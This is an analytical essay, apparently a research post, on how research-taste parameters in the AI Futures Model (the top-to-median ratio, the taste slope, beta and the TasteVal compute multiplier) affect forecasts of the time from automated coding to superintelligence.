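Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) attempt this for part of research taste in *TasteVal*. They give an AI model a research problem and let it propose experiments, which a separate coding agent runs on one chip. They compare the computing time the model needs to reach a given score with the time needed in the best attempt by a human expert. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the time has a compute multiplier of 2. They tested 20 AI models on eight tasks, with 24 experts providing the human attempts.

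The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how fast this multiplier grows as AI becomes more capable. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the model and ran 10,000 simulations.

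| Result with Kokotajlo's parameters | Original taste rate | TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

This comparison also helps estimate the effect of changing the top-to-median ratio. Going from 8 points per doubling to 4.6 raises $m$, the model's rate of taste improvement, by about 74%. If Kokotajlo uses the default ratio of 3.70, raising it to about 9.7 with the slope fixed would increase $m$ by the same amount. An increase in $m$ that large moves his median date for superintelligence by only about a year and a half, although it turns the taste-only singularity from roughly an even chance into the usual result. Raising the ratio itself might move the date somewhat more, since it would also make the SAR more valuable.

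The measured rate is a weak reason to prefer the faster forecast. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, so the result depends on a recent trend continuing. The tasks can also be scored quickly and reliably, and they don't test the skill of choosing which problems to work on. In the simulations, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that this skill improves at the same rate. They describe the results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

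In one check relevant to the worry about easy scoring, they removed the scoring function from four tasks and left the models to devise their own measures of progress. The multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. These drops are similar, so there was no sign that taste improves more slowly on messier problems, but two models and four tasks are too few to rule that out.

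### The ratio and the model's other parameters

Kwa summarises the developers' sensitivity analysis in a comment beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The time from an Automated Coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is "very sensitive" to the taste slope. He lists the top-to-median ratio among six other parameters that could each stretch this period beyond 6.5 years:

- the ratio of top to median research taste
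- how many median-to-top jumps above an SAR an AI needs to match top experts in nearly all cognitive work
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- the research taste of an AC.

Kwa's list shows that a pessimistic value for any one of the six can turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. He doesn't give the settings or results for each, so we can't tell whether the ratio matters more than, for example, an AC's taste.

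The slope matters more than the ratio, even though $b$ depends only on the slope multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio. Halving the slope raises $b$ to about 2.9, and so does taking the square root of the ratio. But the milestones are a fixed number of SDs above the median researcher, so halving the slope also doubles the progress in effective compute that a company needs to reach them. If only taste improves, taking the square root of the ratio makes the step from SAR to SIAR about 4 times as long, while halving the slope makes it about 19 times as long, even if research at the SAR stage starts at the same speed. In reality, growing compute would become the main driver of progress long before then.

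At the default ratio, the slope would also have to rise by only 27%, from 0.41 to about 0.52 SDs per doubling, to produce a taste-only singularity. An error of that size would be unsurprising, because the historical data behind the slope cover skills other than taste.

β, which measures how quickly software progress gets harder, could matter even more. For a similar equation in its simpler model, METR uses a range of 0.3 to 1. Within the AI Futures Model, a β of 0.3 puts the threshold for a taste-only singularity at a ratio of about 4.9. A β of 0.5 puts it at 14, and a β of 1 at nearly 200. The two models measure research effort differently, so their values of β aren't strictly interchangeable. Still, a forecaster who accepts even the middle of METR's range shouldn't expect a taste-only singularity at any plausible ratio, unless AI taste improves faster than the median slope implies.

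In the developers' simulations, which vary many parameters together, 38% of runs meet the condition for a taste-only singularity. In 17% of runs, $b$ is below 0.7, which makes them at least as aggressive as AI 2027. With the other inputs at their medians, the ratio would have to be about 31 to lower $b$ to 0.7. Those runs therefore need a steeper slope, a lower β or a combination of favourable values, not just a higher ratio.

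Takeoff can be fast even when the condition fails. According to Kwa, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters takes five years to get from AC to ASI. Half the runs are at least that fast, but only 38% have a taste-only singularity, so at least 12% of all runs reach ASI within five years without one. Similarly, 43% of runs reach ASI within three years, so at least 5% do so without a taste-only singularity.

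For a given $b$, takeoff is faster in the newer model than in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. The developers' brief investigation suggested that the main reason is compute growth, which AI 2027's forecast leaves out.

Kwa changed a setting for coding ability that controls how much easier each doubling of METR's time horizon is than the last. The modeled takeoff from AC to ASI lasted 2.7 years with the setting at 0.90 and more than four years at 1.00. One of the developers suspected that the higher setting lengthened takeoff by delaying the AC until compute was growing more slowly. He tested this by delaying the AC to around the start of 2040 in two ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. So the length of takeoff depends considerably on when it begins, even when the assumptions about research taste stay the same.

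### Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2. The ratio between top and median researchers affects that estimate only if a forecaster replaces their exchange rate between smarter AI and extra copies with one based on AI 2027's survey. Davidson first used 2.5 for that comparison, then corrected it to 6.25.

With 2.5, r is about 0.35, and with 6.25 it is about 0.7. The correction roughly doubles r, but both values are below 1, so software progress on fixed hardware still slows down.

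The lower figure is probably too low. In that figure, a doubling of an AI's effective training compute counts as only 0.6 doublings of copies, but the company could instead use its better software to run more copies of its existing AI. That would be worth a full doubling and would keep r at about 0.6. On this view, correcting the input moves r only from 0.6 to 0.7.

By this method, the overall ratio would have to be about 14 or 15 for r to rise above 1, and about 25 for r to reach Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. A ratio of 14 or 15 is near the top of the range of 2 to 17 for total progress, and 25 is well above it. Combining the survey with the rest of Davidson and Houlden's estimate therefore suggests that progress on fixed hardware will slow down, whereas their own exchange rate implies that it speeds up at first.

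Changing the exchange rate makes this much difference because the models combine greater efficiency and new capabilities in one measure of software quality. Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how such a measure should weigh the two.

Estimates of r vary even without the survey. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which adds randomness to this kind of feedback loop, uses central estimates from earlier work that put r at about 1.39, though only for illustration. The difference between that value and 1.2 is much smaller than the change in r from replacing the exchange rate with the survey's.

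### The date of coding automation

The ratio has almost no effect on when AI automates coding. AI 2027's takeoff forecast takes that date as given. In the AI Futures Model, the date comes mainly from METR's time horizons, the growth of compute and the speed-up from partly automated coding.

The ratio can affect this date only through AI systems that improve a company's research taste before they can do all its coding. If AI has reached the median researcher's taste by then, as Kokotajlo's settings roughly imply, it would improve the company's overall taste by 8% at a ratio of 2, 12% at the default ratio and 15% at a ratio of 10. Even if that full gain applied throughout the year before the AC, the date would differ by less than a month between the lowest and highest ratios.

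By contrast, METR reports that changing the assumption about how much easier each successive time-horizon doubling becomes could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In METR's own model, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, even without superhuman taste. Its 2032 date for 99% automation depends most on β and on how quickly automation increases with capability, though even a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034.
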